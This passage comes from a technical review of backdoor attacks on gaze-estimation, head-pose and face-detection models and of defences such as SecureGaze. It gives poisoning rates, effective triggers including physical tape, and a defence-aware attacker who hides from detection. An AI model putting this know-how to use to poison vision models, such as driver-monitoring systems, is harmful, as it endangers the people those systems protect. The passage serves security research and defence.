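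The range without the tape depends partly on where the participants were looking. Without the tape, the model should give roughly the true gaze direction, so the "attack error" is roughly the angle between the participant's gaze and the camera. If the webcam is above the middle of the monitor and the participant sits 60 centimetres away, the centre of the screen is 14° from the camera and a lower corner is 34° away. For a gaze spread evenly over the screen, the average is about 20° at that distance and about 12° at one metre.

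The two ranges therefore don't show that the tape made the attack ten times stronger. The range without tape is more useful for estimating the harm. If the outputs without tape were close to the true gaze, the tape moved the estimated direction by about 10° to 19° on average, which is around the 15° needed to prevent a warning in the earlier example of a driver with a phone.

A model trained on a digital square can also react to real tape, even though the square lacks the tape's shading, folds and slant. Experiments on head pose suggest an explanation. Gulyás found that a backdoor also responds to variations of its trigger. A clean-label model trained with a faint brightness pattern had a success rate of 46% with that pattern, but 87% with a much stronger version that was not in its training data.

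The trigger's position also affects how well the attack works. *Backdoor attacks on deep regresion models* (Coster, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the same university, used a small checkerboard as the trigger and poisoned 1% of the images. The average error relative to the false label was 0.5° per angle when the checkerboard was always in the same corner, and 4.1° when its position was random. Gaze estimators usually receive a face crop with a standard size and position, so tape on one part of the face will appear in nearly the same place in every image.

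This makes the attack easier to prepare, because the attacker doesn't need to photograph anyone wearing the tape. It also means a company can't protect itself just by checking that nobody wore anything odd during recording, since someone can edit the images later.

### The Delft bachelor's theses

Van de Meene, Vidican, Gulyás and Coster are among at least ten students who wrote bachelor's theses on such attacks between 2023 and 2025. Their supervisors, Guohao Lan and Lingyu Du, also wrote SecureGaze with two other people. Six of the theses are about gaze and four are about head pose. They often used only one training run per setting, so small differences between their figures mean little, but they give many details missing from the published study, including poisoning rates.

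The earliest is *Backdoor Attack on gaze estimation*, in which Reda (2023) compared about 30 triggers. Small squares mostly failed, while frames around the image and lines across it worked well. Reda used a modified AlexNet, an older and fairly shallow network, and later results suggest that this is partly why the small squares failed. In *Invisible Threats*, Bentsnijder (2024) used the newer ResNet-18 and got an attack error of 0.70° with a yellow square covering 2% of the image, though a square covering 1% had no effect. Coster's attack worked with a single green pixel, though the images were only 100 by 100 pixels.

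Other students spread the trigger over the whole image. *Full Image Backdoor Attacks on Gaze Estimation Networks* (Surdykowski, 2025) compared a regular wave pattern with an irregular one that looked like a slight change in the lighting. The network learned the wave pattern at every strength, but people could see it on close inspection. The lighting pattern was much harder to see, but at its weakest it was also hard for the network to learn. Two students adapted the warping attack, van de Meene for gaze and Styslavski (2024) for head pose in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Regression Using the WaNet Method*.

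The table gives the results for attacks with changed labels.

| Thesis | Task | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Measure | Result with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reda | Gaze | Squares, frames, lines | 10% | Attack error | Squares 6.7° to 12.4°, frames 1.5° to 3.4°, lines below 0.4° |
| Vidican | Gaze | Brightness patterns | About 5% | Attack error | 0.4° to 10.0° |
| Bentsnijder | Gaze | Square, noise, blur, border, filter | 5% | Attack error | 0.1° at best, about 100° where the attack failed |
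| Van de Meene | Gaze | Warp | Not stated | Within 5° of target | 99.2% |
| Surdykowski | Gaze | Waves, lighting pattern | 10% for the waves | Within 5° of target | Waves 100%, lighting pattern 24% to 99% |
| Styslavski | Head pose | Warp | 10% | Within 5° of target | 99.8% |
| Gulyás | Head pose | Brightness patterns | 5% to 50% | All three angles within 10° of zero | 99.95% to 100% |
| Coster | Head pose | One pixel, small checkerboard | 0.1% to 50% | Average error per angle | 0.3° to 1.2° with 2% or more poisoned |

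Three of the students counted an output within 5° of the target as a success, but only Van de Meene reported applying this rule to a clean model as well. On the same warped images, the clean model's output met the rule in 11.7% of cases because some people were looking near the target. The backdoored model's rate was 99.2%, so the backdoor accounts for the difference. A clean baseline would matter much more for Surdykowski's weakest lighting pattern, which had a success rate of 24%. The target there was the camera, and some of the successes may have come from people who were looking towards it.

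Coster's thesis gives the best idea of how few poisoned images an attacker needs. A poisoning rate of 2% worked for all three triggers, and rates up to 10% caused no clear loss of accuracy on clean images. At 0.1%, or about 106 images, the errors were 5° to 37° per angle, depending on the trigger. Coster points out that the false label, a head turned 90° to the side, may have helped the attack because it is rare in the dataset. Vidican, with a different task and trigger, found that 50 poisoned images were too few, as the attack error was 35°. *Backdoor Attacks on 3D Gaze Estimation Models* (E. L.S., 2025) also reports that poisoning a small fraction of the data is enough for a BadNets attack on gaze.

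Styslavski examined how specific a backdoor is to its trigger. The WaNet method normally adds training images with other, random warps and correct labels, so that the network learns to react only to one particular warp. Without these extra images, 44% of randomly warped pictures activated the backdoor, compared with 0.1% when they were included. Depending on how the attacker trains it, a backdoor can react to many related image changes or almost only to its own trigger.

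Most of these models had clean errors of 1° to 2°, well below what gaze estimators usually achieve on people they haven't seen, probably because the same people appeared in the training and test images. Reda tested on a person whose pictures had played almost no part in training, and the clean model's error was 6.1°. The other theses therefore give little evidence about whether a backdoor works equally well on people the model hasn't seen.

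### Fine-tuning in the theses

Several students tried to remove their backdoors by training the model further on clean images. When Vidican retrained only the output layer of the gaze models, the attack error rose from between 0.4° and 10° to between 16° and 23°. Also retraining the layer before it raised the error to 36° for the wave pattern and 72° to 78° for the other two. The outputs therefore moved away from the target, but Vidican doesn't report the defended error, which is needed to tell whether they became correct.

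Bentsnijder's result is easier to interpret because it includes a clean model for comparison. Bentsnijder removed 20% of the network and retrained the rest on 3,000 clean images, which raised the attack error from 0.12° to 99.58°. The clean model's attack error was 100.43°, so the backdoor had almost no effect after the repair. The repaired model's error on clean images was 1.21°, slightly above the clean model's 1.00°. However, Bentsnijder tried this repair on only one trigger.

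Styslavski's repair looks just as complete when judged only by the success rate, which fell from 99.9% to 0.4%. The attack error rose from 1.8° to 43.8°. In another of Styslavski's experiments, the warp was too weak for the network to learn, and the attack error was 58.3°. The repaired model's outputs were thus still about 14° closer to the target, on average, than one would expect without a backdoor. A success rule with a 5° cut-off does not capture this remaining pull, which could still matter in a system that acts on smaller errors.

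Styslavski also had a clean version of the attacker's full dataset, which most defenders lack. A company that buys a finished model may have only a few hundred trusted images. Mirinski (2024), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks for Deep Regression Models*, likewise adapted fine-tuning as a defence for head pose models.

### Whether the study was the first

Du and colleagues claim to be the first to study this threat. But Reda had put backdoors into gaze estimators almost two years earlier, and by the summer of 2024 five more students had done the same or attacked head pose models. Since Lan and Du supervised all of these projects, the claim is fair if it refers to the research group and to published papers. The theses are not independent confirmation, because they come from the same group and mostly use the same dataset and network.

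Earlier attacks had already put backdoors in other regression models. Vidican mentions a 2021 attack on a model that prices financial derivatives from a short list of numbers. *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on regression models that take images as input. These models estimate how many people are in a picture, and the attacker aims to make the estimate far too high or too low.

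An attacker who wants to hide a crowd from a crowd-counting model only needs the count to be much too low, whereas an attack on gaze estimation usually has to produce a particular direction or at least a particular region. Du and colleagues add a comparison of five attacks on gaze estimators, a defence designed for such estimators, and the tape trial. None of the theses tested a physical trigger. Coster wanted to, but lacked the resources to photograph people with one.

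### Conditions that the tape trial did not cover

Du and colleagues didn't test the tape in a car. Their participants faced a monitor, while a driver turns to check mirrors and side roads, which can hide one side of the face from the camera. Sunlight and shadows also change quickly on the road. The trial had only four participants, too few to show much about how the effect varies with skin tone, glasses or beards, although a white patch stands out more on some faces than on others.

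The trial also used an ordinary webcam, whereas most driver-monitoring systems use infrared cameras. How bright tape looks in infrared depends on its material, not its visible colour, so white tape might look grey or blend in with the skin. An attacker could look for a material that stands out, but would then also need poisoned infrared images for training, and the trial did not test how well that would work.

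Du and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves rather than a commercial driver-monitoring system, so they didn't have to get poisoned images past a manufacturer's checks.

The attack error is an average over separate images, so it doesn't show how the readings change from one moment to the next. The tape can blur when the head moves or leave view for half a second, and the trial doesn't show how often that would interrupt the false readings.

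## SecureGaze: detecting and repairing a backdoored gaze model

SecureGaze is a defence that checks whether a finished gaze model from a supplier or a public website has a backdoor. It is a form of trigger inversion, so it needs the model's weights and a clean reference set but not the training data. It searches for a small change to face images that makes the model give the same gaze direction for all of them. If a very small change is enough, the defender treats the model as backdoored and uses the change to retrain it.

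Du and colleagues tested SecureGaze against the five attacks and the tape described above. SecureGaze grew out of DRMGuard, a defense designed for regression models in general and presented in *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Du's doctoral thesis, *Efficient and trustworthy gaze estimation* (2026), repeats the SecureGaze study and discusses its limits.

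### Why defences for classifiers don't carry over

A gaze model has no list of labels for Neural Cleanse to search, but a defender could divide the possible gaze directions into a grid. With yaw from −60° to 60°, pitch from −40° to 40° and steps of 5°, the grid would have 425 targets. SecureGaze needs 12 minutes for one search, so at that rate the scan would take 85 hours. The results would also be hard to interpret, because Neural Cleanse relies on one label standing out from the rest, and a backdoor with the target (0°, 0°) also brings the output close to neighboring directions such as (5°, 0°) and (0°, −5°).

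The last layer of the network causes a different problem. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score (arg max). If a few neurons that respond to the trigger add 20 points to the score of the attacker's class, and everything else in the image moves the scores by only 3 or 4 points, the classifier always picks the attacker's class. Defences such as pruning look for this small group of neurons. A gaze model instead outputs a weighted sum of its features as an angle, so a change in any feature with a non-zero weight changes the answer. The trigger has to control the whole sum to produce the same direction for every face.

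Du and colleagues conclude that all the neurons take part in the backdoor, but this doesn't strictly follow, because a few features with large weights could still dominate the sum. The poor performance of pruning-based defences in their tests is better evidence. Even that evidence is mixed, because Bentsnijder removed a gaze backdoor by pruning and retraining, although the retraining may have been mainly responsible.

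### What a backdoor does to the last layer

Let h be the list of features that the network computes for one image. For each output angle j (yaw or pitch), the last layer has a list of weights wⱼ and a constant bⱼ. Its output is

outputⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ = |wⱼ| |h| cos αⱼ + bⱼ.

Here |h| is the length of the vector h in feature space, and αⱼ is the angle between h and the vector wⱼ. This angle is also in feature space and is not a gaze angle.

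If a backdoor works, the output is nearly the same for every triggered image. The weights and the constant never change after training, so |h| cos αⱼ must also be nearly the same for all of them. One would therefore expect both the length and the angle to vary less with the trigger than without it. Du and colleagues check this with two ratios:

ratio of angle variance = average over j of (variance of αⱼ with the trigger ÷ variance of αⱼ without it)

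ratio of norm variance = variance of |h| with the trigger ÷ variance of |h| without it.

The table gives both ratios for gaze models trained on MPIIFaceGaze and for head pose models trained on the Biwi dataset. The head pose ratios come from the DRMGuard study.

| Attack | Angle ratio, gaze | Norm ratio, gaze | Angle ratio, head pose | Norm ratio, head pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.043 | 1.45 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |
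| Input-aware | 0.049 | 2.57 | 0.0015 | 0.0046 |
| Clean-label | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.080 | 0.034 |
| WaNet | 0.031 | 0.85 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 |

With the trigger, the variance of the angle in the gaze models falls to between 3.1% and 4.9% of its normal value, so the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, falls to about a fifth. If the angle normally varied by 5° from face to face, it would vary by about 1° with the trigger.

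The length is a much less dependable sign. With the input-aware attack, it varied more than twice as much as normal. Du and colleagues explain in the DRMGuard study that the angles in such cases are almost 90°. The cosine of 90° is zero, so the length hardly affects the output, which stays close to the constant bⱼ.

A low angle ratio results mostly from the attack's success, so it isn't independent evidence of a backdoor. A defender also can't compute it directly without the trigger, but can use it to guide a search for a change to the images that produces a low ratio.

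### The search for a trigger

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger by one pattern and one mask. SecureGaze instead uses a generator, a small neural network that takes a face image x and returns an altered version. The generator can alter each image differently, so it can also imitate a warp or the triggers of the input-aware attack. Du and colleagues first train it on the clean reference set for 5,000 steps. They then train it for another 2,000 steps to make the following sum as small as possible, where x′ is the altered image, G is the gaze model and d is the number of output angles:

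(λ₁ / d) · Σⱼ variance of Gⱼ(x′) + λ₂ · angle ratio + average of |x′ − x|.

The variance term measures how much the model's outputs differ across the altered images. It is small when the model gives them all the same gaze direction, whatever that direction is, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's target direction. The average output at the end of the search estimates that target. In the DRMGuard tests, this estimate settled close to the real target for all four attacks, which could help a defender work out what an attacker wanted.

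The angle term is the ratio from the previous section, computed with the altered images in place of triggered ones. It steers the search towards changes that affect the feature space as a backdoor would. The last term adds up the changes to all the pixel values and keeps them small. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms and are 20 and 800 for gaze models.

The search goes wrong when it uses only this sum. Du and colleagues tried it on a model whose trigger was a red square in the bottom right corner. The generator smeared the eyes and left the corner unchanged. Smearing the eyes removes most of the information a gaze model needs, so its outputs become similar even if it has no backdoor.

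To prevent this, SecureGaze makes changes to the eyes less effective. It computes how strongly the model's output reacts to a slight change in each pixel, which gives a sensitivity map T with values from 0 to just under 1. It then mixes the generator's image M(x) with the original:

x′ = (1 − T) · M(x) + T · x.

A pixel with a sensitivity of 0.9, perhaps at the edge of an iris, gets only a tenth of the change the generator proposes, while a pixel in the corner with a sensitivity of 0.1 gets nine tenths. When Du and colleagues left the map out of DRMGuard, it flagged all ten clean models in the test as backdoored. None of the tests used glasses as the trigger, so it is unclear how well the search works when the trigger is next to the eyes.

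### The threshold and the repair

After the search, the defender averages the total pixel change over the clean reference set. SecureGaze flags the model if this average is below 3% of the sum of the pixel values in the brightest reference image.

Du and colleagues set this threshold by running the search on ten clean models and subtracting two standard deviations from the mean change. DRMGuard had already used 3% but did not explain where it came from.

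To repair a flagged model, the defender applies the generator to the reference images and keeps their correct labels. The defender then trains the model on equal numbers of original and altered images for 300 short steps, so that it learns to give the right gaze direction even when something like the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues used the same idea to repair classifiers with the patches found by Neural Cleanse.

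On a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card, the search takes about 12 minutes and uses about 10 gigabytes of memory. The repair takes about 100 seconds. Both run once, before anyone uses the model, so they don't slow down the camera software.

### How many backdoored models it found

Du and colleagues trained 20 clean models and 20 backdoored models per attack on each of two datasets. On MPIIFaceGaze, SecureGaze detected all 100 backdoored models but also flagged 3 of the 20 clean ones. On GazeCapture, it detected 99 of the 100 backdoored models, missing one with an input-aware backdoor, and flagged 2 of the 20 clean ones.

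The paper reports these results as an accuracy for each attack, with 92.5% for all five attacks on MPIIFaceGaze and 95% for four of the five on GazeCapture. The ten figures are not fully independent, because each compares 20 backdoored models with the same 20 clean models from that dataset. The same three mistakes on clean models therefore account for all five figures of 92.5%. The study has only 40 clean gaze models across the two datasets, and SecureGaze flagged 5 of them.

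For comparison, Du and colleagues adapted two classifier defences, Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, by letting the search choose the target direction as well as the trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues had proposed FeatureRE to find triggers that Neural Cleanse misses. The table reports ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model needs a smaller change than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each cell gives the result for MPIIFaceGaze first and GazeCapture second.

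| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | SecureGaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.400 / 0.417 | 0.561 / 0.528 | 0.995 / 0.995 |
| Input-aware | 0.311 / 0.605 | 0.512 / 0.531 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Clean-label | 0.002 / 0.026 | 0.444 / 0.461 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| WaNet | 0.828 / 0.630 | 0.508 / 0.601 | 0.995 / 0.967 |

FeatureRE did little better than guessing. It looks for a small group of features that carries the backdoor, but Du and colleagues observed that it couldn't find a change that made the outputs agree.

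Neural Cleanse's value of 0.002 means that almost every model with a clean-label backdoor needed a larger change than almost every clean model. The two groups were easy to tell apart, but the difference was the reverse of what the method assumes. One possible reason is that this attack also trains the model on images with adversarial changes, which may make its outputs harder to shift. A defender couldn't use this pattern without knowing which attack to expect, because the WaNet results show the opposite pattern.

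SecureGaze separates backdoored models from clean ones almost perfectly, so most of its mistakes come from the threshold. For the clean-label and input-aware attacks on MPIIFaceGaze, every backdoored model needed a smaller change than every clean one, and a lower threshold would have classified all of these models correctly. The difficulty is choosing that threshold without already knowing which models have a backdoor.

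### Why the threshold flags too many clean models

Du and colleagues assume that the changes needed by clean models follow a normal distribution, so only about 2% of clean models should be more than two standard deviations below the mean. Estimating the mean and standard deviation from just ten models raises the expected share to 4–5%, or about one model in 20. SecureGaze flagged three of 20 clean models on MPIIFaceGaze. That could be chance, since the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 38%. But DRMGuard, with the same threshold, flagged 5 of 30 clean models in its largest test, which also suggests a rate of around 15%.

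Du and colleagues attribute the remaining mistakes to the fixed weights λ₁ and λ₂ and suggest adjusting these weights during the search. They write that for wrongly flagged models, the search makes the outputs agree without limiting the size of the change. This is hard to reconcile with their own rule, because a large change would have put these models above the threshold, and SecureGaze would not have flagged them. They also expect smaller weights to help with such models, but in their own tests, lowering λ₂ from 800 to 600 raised the number of flagged clean models from 3 to 11 out of 20.

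When tested without the angle term, SecureGaze flagged all 20 clean models as well as all 20 backdoored ones. According to Du and colleagues, the search could no longer make the outputs agree, so it only kept the change to the images small. The detection rule uses only the size of that change, so a failed search counts as proof of a backdoor. A defender could avoid this by also checking whether the altered images get similar gaze directions, which takes seconds.

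The clean models in these tests are also more alike than those a buyer would encounter. On each dataset, all 20 share a network design and training images, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the images. A buyer has to judge one model from an unfamiliar source, and would need comparable clean models to set a suitable threshold. A buyer who could train those would have less reason to buy a model.

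### How many alarms would be real

At least half of the models in the tests had a backdoor. Among the models that people download or buy, the share is unknown but presumably much lower. If 10 out of 1,000 models had a backdoor, and SecureGaze performed as it did on MPIIFaceGaze, where it found every backdoored model and flagged 15% of the clean ones, it would flag all 10 backdoored models and about 150 clean ones.

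| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Clean | 149 | 841 | 990 |
| Total | 159 | 841 | 1,000 |

Only 10 of the 159 flagged models, or about 6%, have a backdoor. With the 10% false-positive rate from GazeCapture, that share would be about 9%. The uncertainty about the 15% false-positive rate matters more, because the share would be about 24% at the low end of its range (3%) and about 3% at the high end (38%).

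A flag is therefore weak grounds for accusing a supplier. It is more useful for choosing which models to examine further, because in this example a model without a flag is almost certainly clean. Repairing all 159 flagged models would take under five hours of computing, compared with 200 hours for the search.

The main harm from a false alarm might be that the defender repairs a clean model and makes it less accurate. Du and colleagues don't measure this. They don't try the repair on clean models, and they report the errors of repaired models only on triggered images.

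### DRMGuard and tests on other data

SecureGaze uses the same objective function as the earlier DRMGuard and protects the eyes in the same way, with a method the DRMGuard paper calls "momentum reverse trigger". The two papers' repair figures for four attacks on MPIIFaceGaze also match apart from rounding, so the later paper doesn't confirm them independently.

The main change was a wider range of tests. The SecureGaze study doubled the number of models per test to 20 clean and 20 backdoored, and added GazeCapture, the invisible attack, two more rival repair methods and the tape trial. Du's thesis also reports results for ETH-XGaze, a gaze dataset with over a million images and a wider range of head positions. The table lists tests of both versions against the WaNet attack. The models used ResNet-18 unless the table names another network.

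| Version | Data | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRMGuard | MPIIFaceGaze | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| DRMGuard | MPIIFaceGaze, larger test | 29 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| DRMGuard | MPIIFaceGaze, ResNet-34 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DRMGuard | MPIIFaceGaze, MobileNet | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DRMGuard | ColumbiaGaze | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DRMGuard | Biwi (head pose) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
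| DRMGuard | Pandora (head pose) | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| SecureGaze | ETH-XGaze | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| SecureGaze | Biwi (head pose) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| SecureGaze | Pandora (head pose) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The earlier results are less consistent, and DRMGuard missed three of the ten backdoors in MobileNet. MobileNet is a compact network for phones and other small devices, so it is closer than ResNet-18 to what a car might use.

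The worst result was on ColumbiaGaze, where DRMGuard was right about only 14 of 20 models. The clean reference set was a tenth of the dataset's 5,880 images, or 588. A small reference set makes false alarms more likely because it is easier to find a change that works on a few images than on many. When Du and colleagues halved the reference set for MPIIFaceGaze to about 2,250 images, SecureGaze flagged 4 clean models instead of 3. They didn't test SecureGaze on ColumbiaGaze, so its performance is unknown with a few hundred images, which is all that many defenders would have.

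The apparent improvement to a perfect score on Pandora may be due to a different threshold. DRMGuard used 3% for every dataset, whereas SecureGaze used 5% for head pose. A higher threshold makes it easier to catch backdoored models like the three that DRMGuard missed. Du and colleagues don't explain why they chose 5%. If they chose it after seeing how these models behaved, the results would be better than a defender could expect on an unfamiliar model.

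### How well the repair works

The table gives the average errors on triggered images before and after the repair.

| Dataset and attack | Attack error before | Attack error after | Defended error before | Defended error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPIIFaceGaze, BadNets | 3.25° | 17.2° | 14.8° | 3.59° |
| MPIIFaceGaze, input-aware | 3.19° | 15.6° | 14.4° | 3.50° |
| MPIIFaceGaze, clean-label | 0.72° | 16.4° | 15.4° | 2.51° |
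| MPIIFaceGaze, WaNet | 1.31° | 15.3° | 15.9° | 3.29° |
| MPIIFaceGaze, invisible | 3.04° | 14.2° | 14.4° | 4.12° |
| GazeCapture, BadNets | 1.09° | 17.7° | 20.0° | 3.65° |
| GazeCapture, input-aware | 1.54° | 10.2° | 10.6° | 3.77° |
| GazeCapture, clean-label | 2.45° | 10.9° | 9.85° | 3.20° |
| GazeCapture, WaNet | 2.51° | 9.57° | 9.55° | 3.66° |
| GazeCapture, invisible | 0.91° | 19.2° | 19.4° | 3.90° |

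After the repair, the attack error is about as large as the defended error was before it. This is expected if the repair works, since both then roughly equal the average angle between the target and the true gaze. The more useful result is the defended error after the repair, which is 2.5° to 4.1° on triggered images. A clean model in the DRMGuard tests had an error of 2.35° on ordinary MPIIFaceGaze images, so the trigger still increases the error after the repair, but usually by less than 2°.

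The repair also worked on head pose estimation. On triggered images, the error, measured as the average absolute difference per angle, fell from 25.2° to 1.10° on Biwi and from 22.8° to 2.71° on Pandora.

These results depend on a favourable clean reference set. Du and colleagues split each dataset at random by image, using 80% for training, 10% for the reference set and the rest for the final test. The same 15 people in MPIIFaceGaze therefore appear in all three parts, often with the same camera and background. This gives the defender about 4,500 correctly labelled pictures of the people in the attacker's training set. A carmaker that bought a model would have to use pictures of other people. Splitting the data by person would show how much worse the detection and repair become.

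The comparison with other repair methods raises the question of how much the search contributes. The following figures, from the DRMGuard study, are for a single model with a WaNet backdoor. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes neurons that react unusually strongly to small disturbances.

| Repair | Defended error | Attack error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9° | 1.3° |
| Fine-pruning | 16.8° | 6.7° |
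| ANP | 13.1° | 4.9° |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 4.3° | 14.0° |
| DRMGuard | 3.3° | 15.4° |

Pruning methods did badly. Fine-pruning moved the outputs away from the target but not towards the true gaze direction, and its defended error was larger than with no repair. It would have looked like a partial success if judged by the attack error alone.

Plain fine-tuning did nearly as well as DRMGuard. It cut the defended error from 15.9° to 4.3° without a trigger, a generator or a decision about whether the model is backdoored. DRMGuard's search reduced the error by about 1° more. The search's advantage could be larger against a small patch in a corner, since further training on clean images hardly weakened the BadNets backdoors in Wang and colleagues' classifiers. That result may not apply to a warp, which affects the whole image. Du and colleagues' later comparison also used the WaNet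 attack on MPIIFaceGaze. It added two repair methods, which also did worse than SecureGaze, but it doesn't show how well fine-tuning would work against a patch.

### The tape trial after the repair

Du and colleagues also repaired the model that reacted to white tape and recorded the four participants again. During the recordings, a red square appeared for two seconds in each corner of the monitor in turn, and the participants followed it with their eyes. The table gives the attack errors.

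| Participant | Tape, before repair | Tape, after repair | No tape, before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71° | 15.9° | 17.1° |
| 2 | 1.07° | 16.6° | 18.9° |
| 3 | 0.98° | 10.3° | 11.2° |
| 4 | 1.17° | 7.6° | 9.77° |

After the repair, the model's outputs for faces with the tape formed four clusters, one for each corner of the screen, and overlapped with its outputs for faces without tape. This is stronger evidence that the repair worked than the errors in the table, because a damaged model could also have a large attack error, but its outputs wouldn't follow the square from corner to corner.

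The repair may have left a trace of the backdoor. For all four participants, the outputs with tape were still 0.9° to 2.3° closer to the target than the outputs without it. Differences between the recordings, such as how people held their heads, could also explain this. Du and colleagues give only the attack error for each participant, and the defended error would help to decide between these explanations. They also don't report whether SecureGaze flagged this model, so the retest supports the repair but not the detection.

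### An attacker who knows the defence

Du and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how SecureGaze works and trains the model to hide the low angle ratio. A mild version of this attack made the backdoor less precise and didn't affect detection. A stronger version caused SecureGaze to make many more mistakes, but the attack error was so large that Du and colleagues consider this version ineffective.

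That judgement may not hold for a distraction warning, because even an imprecise backdoor could move the gaze reading into another zone and suppress some warnings. The test also covers only one way to attack the defence, with one type of trigger and one dataset. Du and colleagues call for tests with other informed attackers.

### Large triggers and several triggers

Du writes in the thesis that SecureGaze may fail if the trigger is large, such as a face mask. The search would have to make a large change to imitate the trigger, and the model would stay above the threshold. The red square in the tests covers 20 by 20 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, or 0.8%. A trigger that covers a fifth of the image would exceed the 3% limit unless it changed the pixels it covers by less than about 15% of the average brightness of the brightest reference image. The search might still find a smaller change with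 the same effect, but nobody has tested this.

This gap is important because, according to Du, an attacker could use everyday objects such as glasses and face masks. Neural Cleanse has the same weakness.

Du also leaves models with several triggers and several target directions to future work. The DRMGuard study included a small test on ten such models, each with two warps that had different targets. DRMGuard flagged all ten, along with one of ten clean models. The variance term explains why this can work, since the search needs to find only one trigger. But a repair based on that trigger could leave the other in place, and the study reports only detection for these models.

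### Later work

The Delft group published the experiment code and a video of the tape trial in November 2025 as *Data pertaining to Chapter 3 of the PhD dissertation* (2025), so other researchers can check the results.

A related study from April 2026, *Follow My Eyes*, deals with models that predict a scanpath, the series of points in a picture that a viewer will look at and the time spent on each. Like gaze estimation models, these models output continuous numbers, but their input is a picture and a task, not an image of the viewer's eyes. In one test, where the task was a written question, an attacker could inflate the predicted viewing times by poisoning 10% of the training data. The attack succeeded 83.1% of the time with a trigger in the text but less than 10% of the time with a visual patch, hardly more than the 5% that a clean model would produce by chance.

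The two strongest repair methods in that study were fine-pruning and neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and uses it to guide the original's repair. Neither method removed the backdoors while keeping the model usable. After fine-pruning, an attack that inserts false points into the scanpath still succeeded 27% and 37% of the time, and fine-pruning did more damage to normal predictions.

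## Attacks on the face detector that runs before gaze estimation

The face detector that crops the image for a gaze estimator is usually a separate network, so an attacker who has poisoned the detector could distort the gaze readings even if the gaze model is clean. The experiments described here concern face recognition. Their relevance to gaze estimation is an inference, based on the fact that both tasks begin with the same steps.

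### How a detection error reaches later stages

For each face, a detector outputs a bounding box, a confidence score and the positions of a few landmarks, usually the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. The alignment step uses these landmarks to put the eyes in the same two places in every crop, so the next network has less variation to handle.

Alignment is a fixed calculation that depends on correct landmarks. If the landmarks on an upright face are tilted by 30°, the crop shows a face tilted by 30°, and the next network's training data may include few or no such faces. Gaze software such as OpenGaze also estimates head orientation from the landmarks, so one error can affect two inputs.

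RetinaFace, a widely used face detector, starts from a large set of preset boxes. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) attacks a version with 16,800 of them. For each preset box, the network outputs four numbers for the face's box, one for the confidence and ten for the coordinates of five landmarks. The software then discards duplicates and boxes with low confidence. The landmark coordinates are continuous numbers, like a gaze direction, while the confidence score is for a yes-or-no classification.

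### False faces and displaced landmarks

Le Roux and colleagues attacked both kinds of output. In the face-generation attack, they pasted a square pattern at a random place in some training images and labelled each pattern as a face, with five evenly spaced landmarks. The detector learned to report a face wherever the pattern appeared. In the landmark-shift attack, they put a trigger on every face in the poisoned images and rotated the landmark labels by 30°.

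The detectors' training data came from WIDER-Face, a public collection of photographs with labelled faces, and the test images were pictures of celebrities. The experiments used two network designs, the compact MobileNetV2 and the larger ResNet50, and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The trigger was either a patch or a faint wave pattern.

For false faces, the success rate is the detector's average precision on the triggers, a standard score that is high if a detector finds nearly all the objects and reports few that aren't there. For landmarks, the success rate is the share of faces on which the predicted landmarks are closer to the rotated positions than to the true ones, so a predicted rotation of just over 15° counts as a success. The table gives the best results that combined a high success rate with an inconspicuous trigger, all at a poisoning rate of 5%.

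| Attack | Trigger | Success, MobileNetV2 | Success, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False face | Patch | 95.5% | 96.7% |
| False face | Wave | 92.3% | 95.4% |
| Landmark shift | Patch | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Landmark shift | Wave | 92.0% | 98.3% |

On clean images, the average precision of these detectors was within 0.4 percentage points of a clean detector's. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the false-face attack still worked with strong triggers, but the landmark attack failed in every setting but one, where its success rate was 58.1%. In another test, a detector learned to swap the left eye with the left corner of the mouth instead of rotating the landmarks, with a success rate of 78.1%.

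Le Roux and colleagues also printed the patches on white paper and held them in front of a camera. The false face appeared consistently, but the landmarks flickered between their true and false positions. In a car, this flicker would limit the effect on a distraction timer that ignores short interruptions.

### Proposed defences for the detector

Le Roux and colleagues propose several defences but tested none. For false faces, they recommend existing programs that scan object detectors for backdoors. They know of no such tool for landmarks.

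They also suggest running a second, independently trained detector and comparing the results. But two clean detectors may also disagree about faces that are turned away or partly covered, so the system needs a rule for such cases.

Another proposal is to check the geometry of the face, for example that the eyes are above the nose and the corners of the mouth are below it. This would catch the swapped eye and mouth corner. It would probably miss the 30° rotation, which leaves the eyes above the nose and the mouth below it on a typical upright face. A limit on tilt would catch the rotation but would also reject people who tilt their heads. With video, a system could look for landmarks that jump by 30° between frames, which a real head can't do. That would detect the flicker seen with the printed triggers, but not a trigger that works steadily.

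### Which attacks survive a whole system

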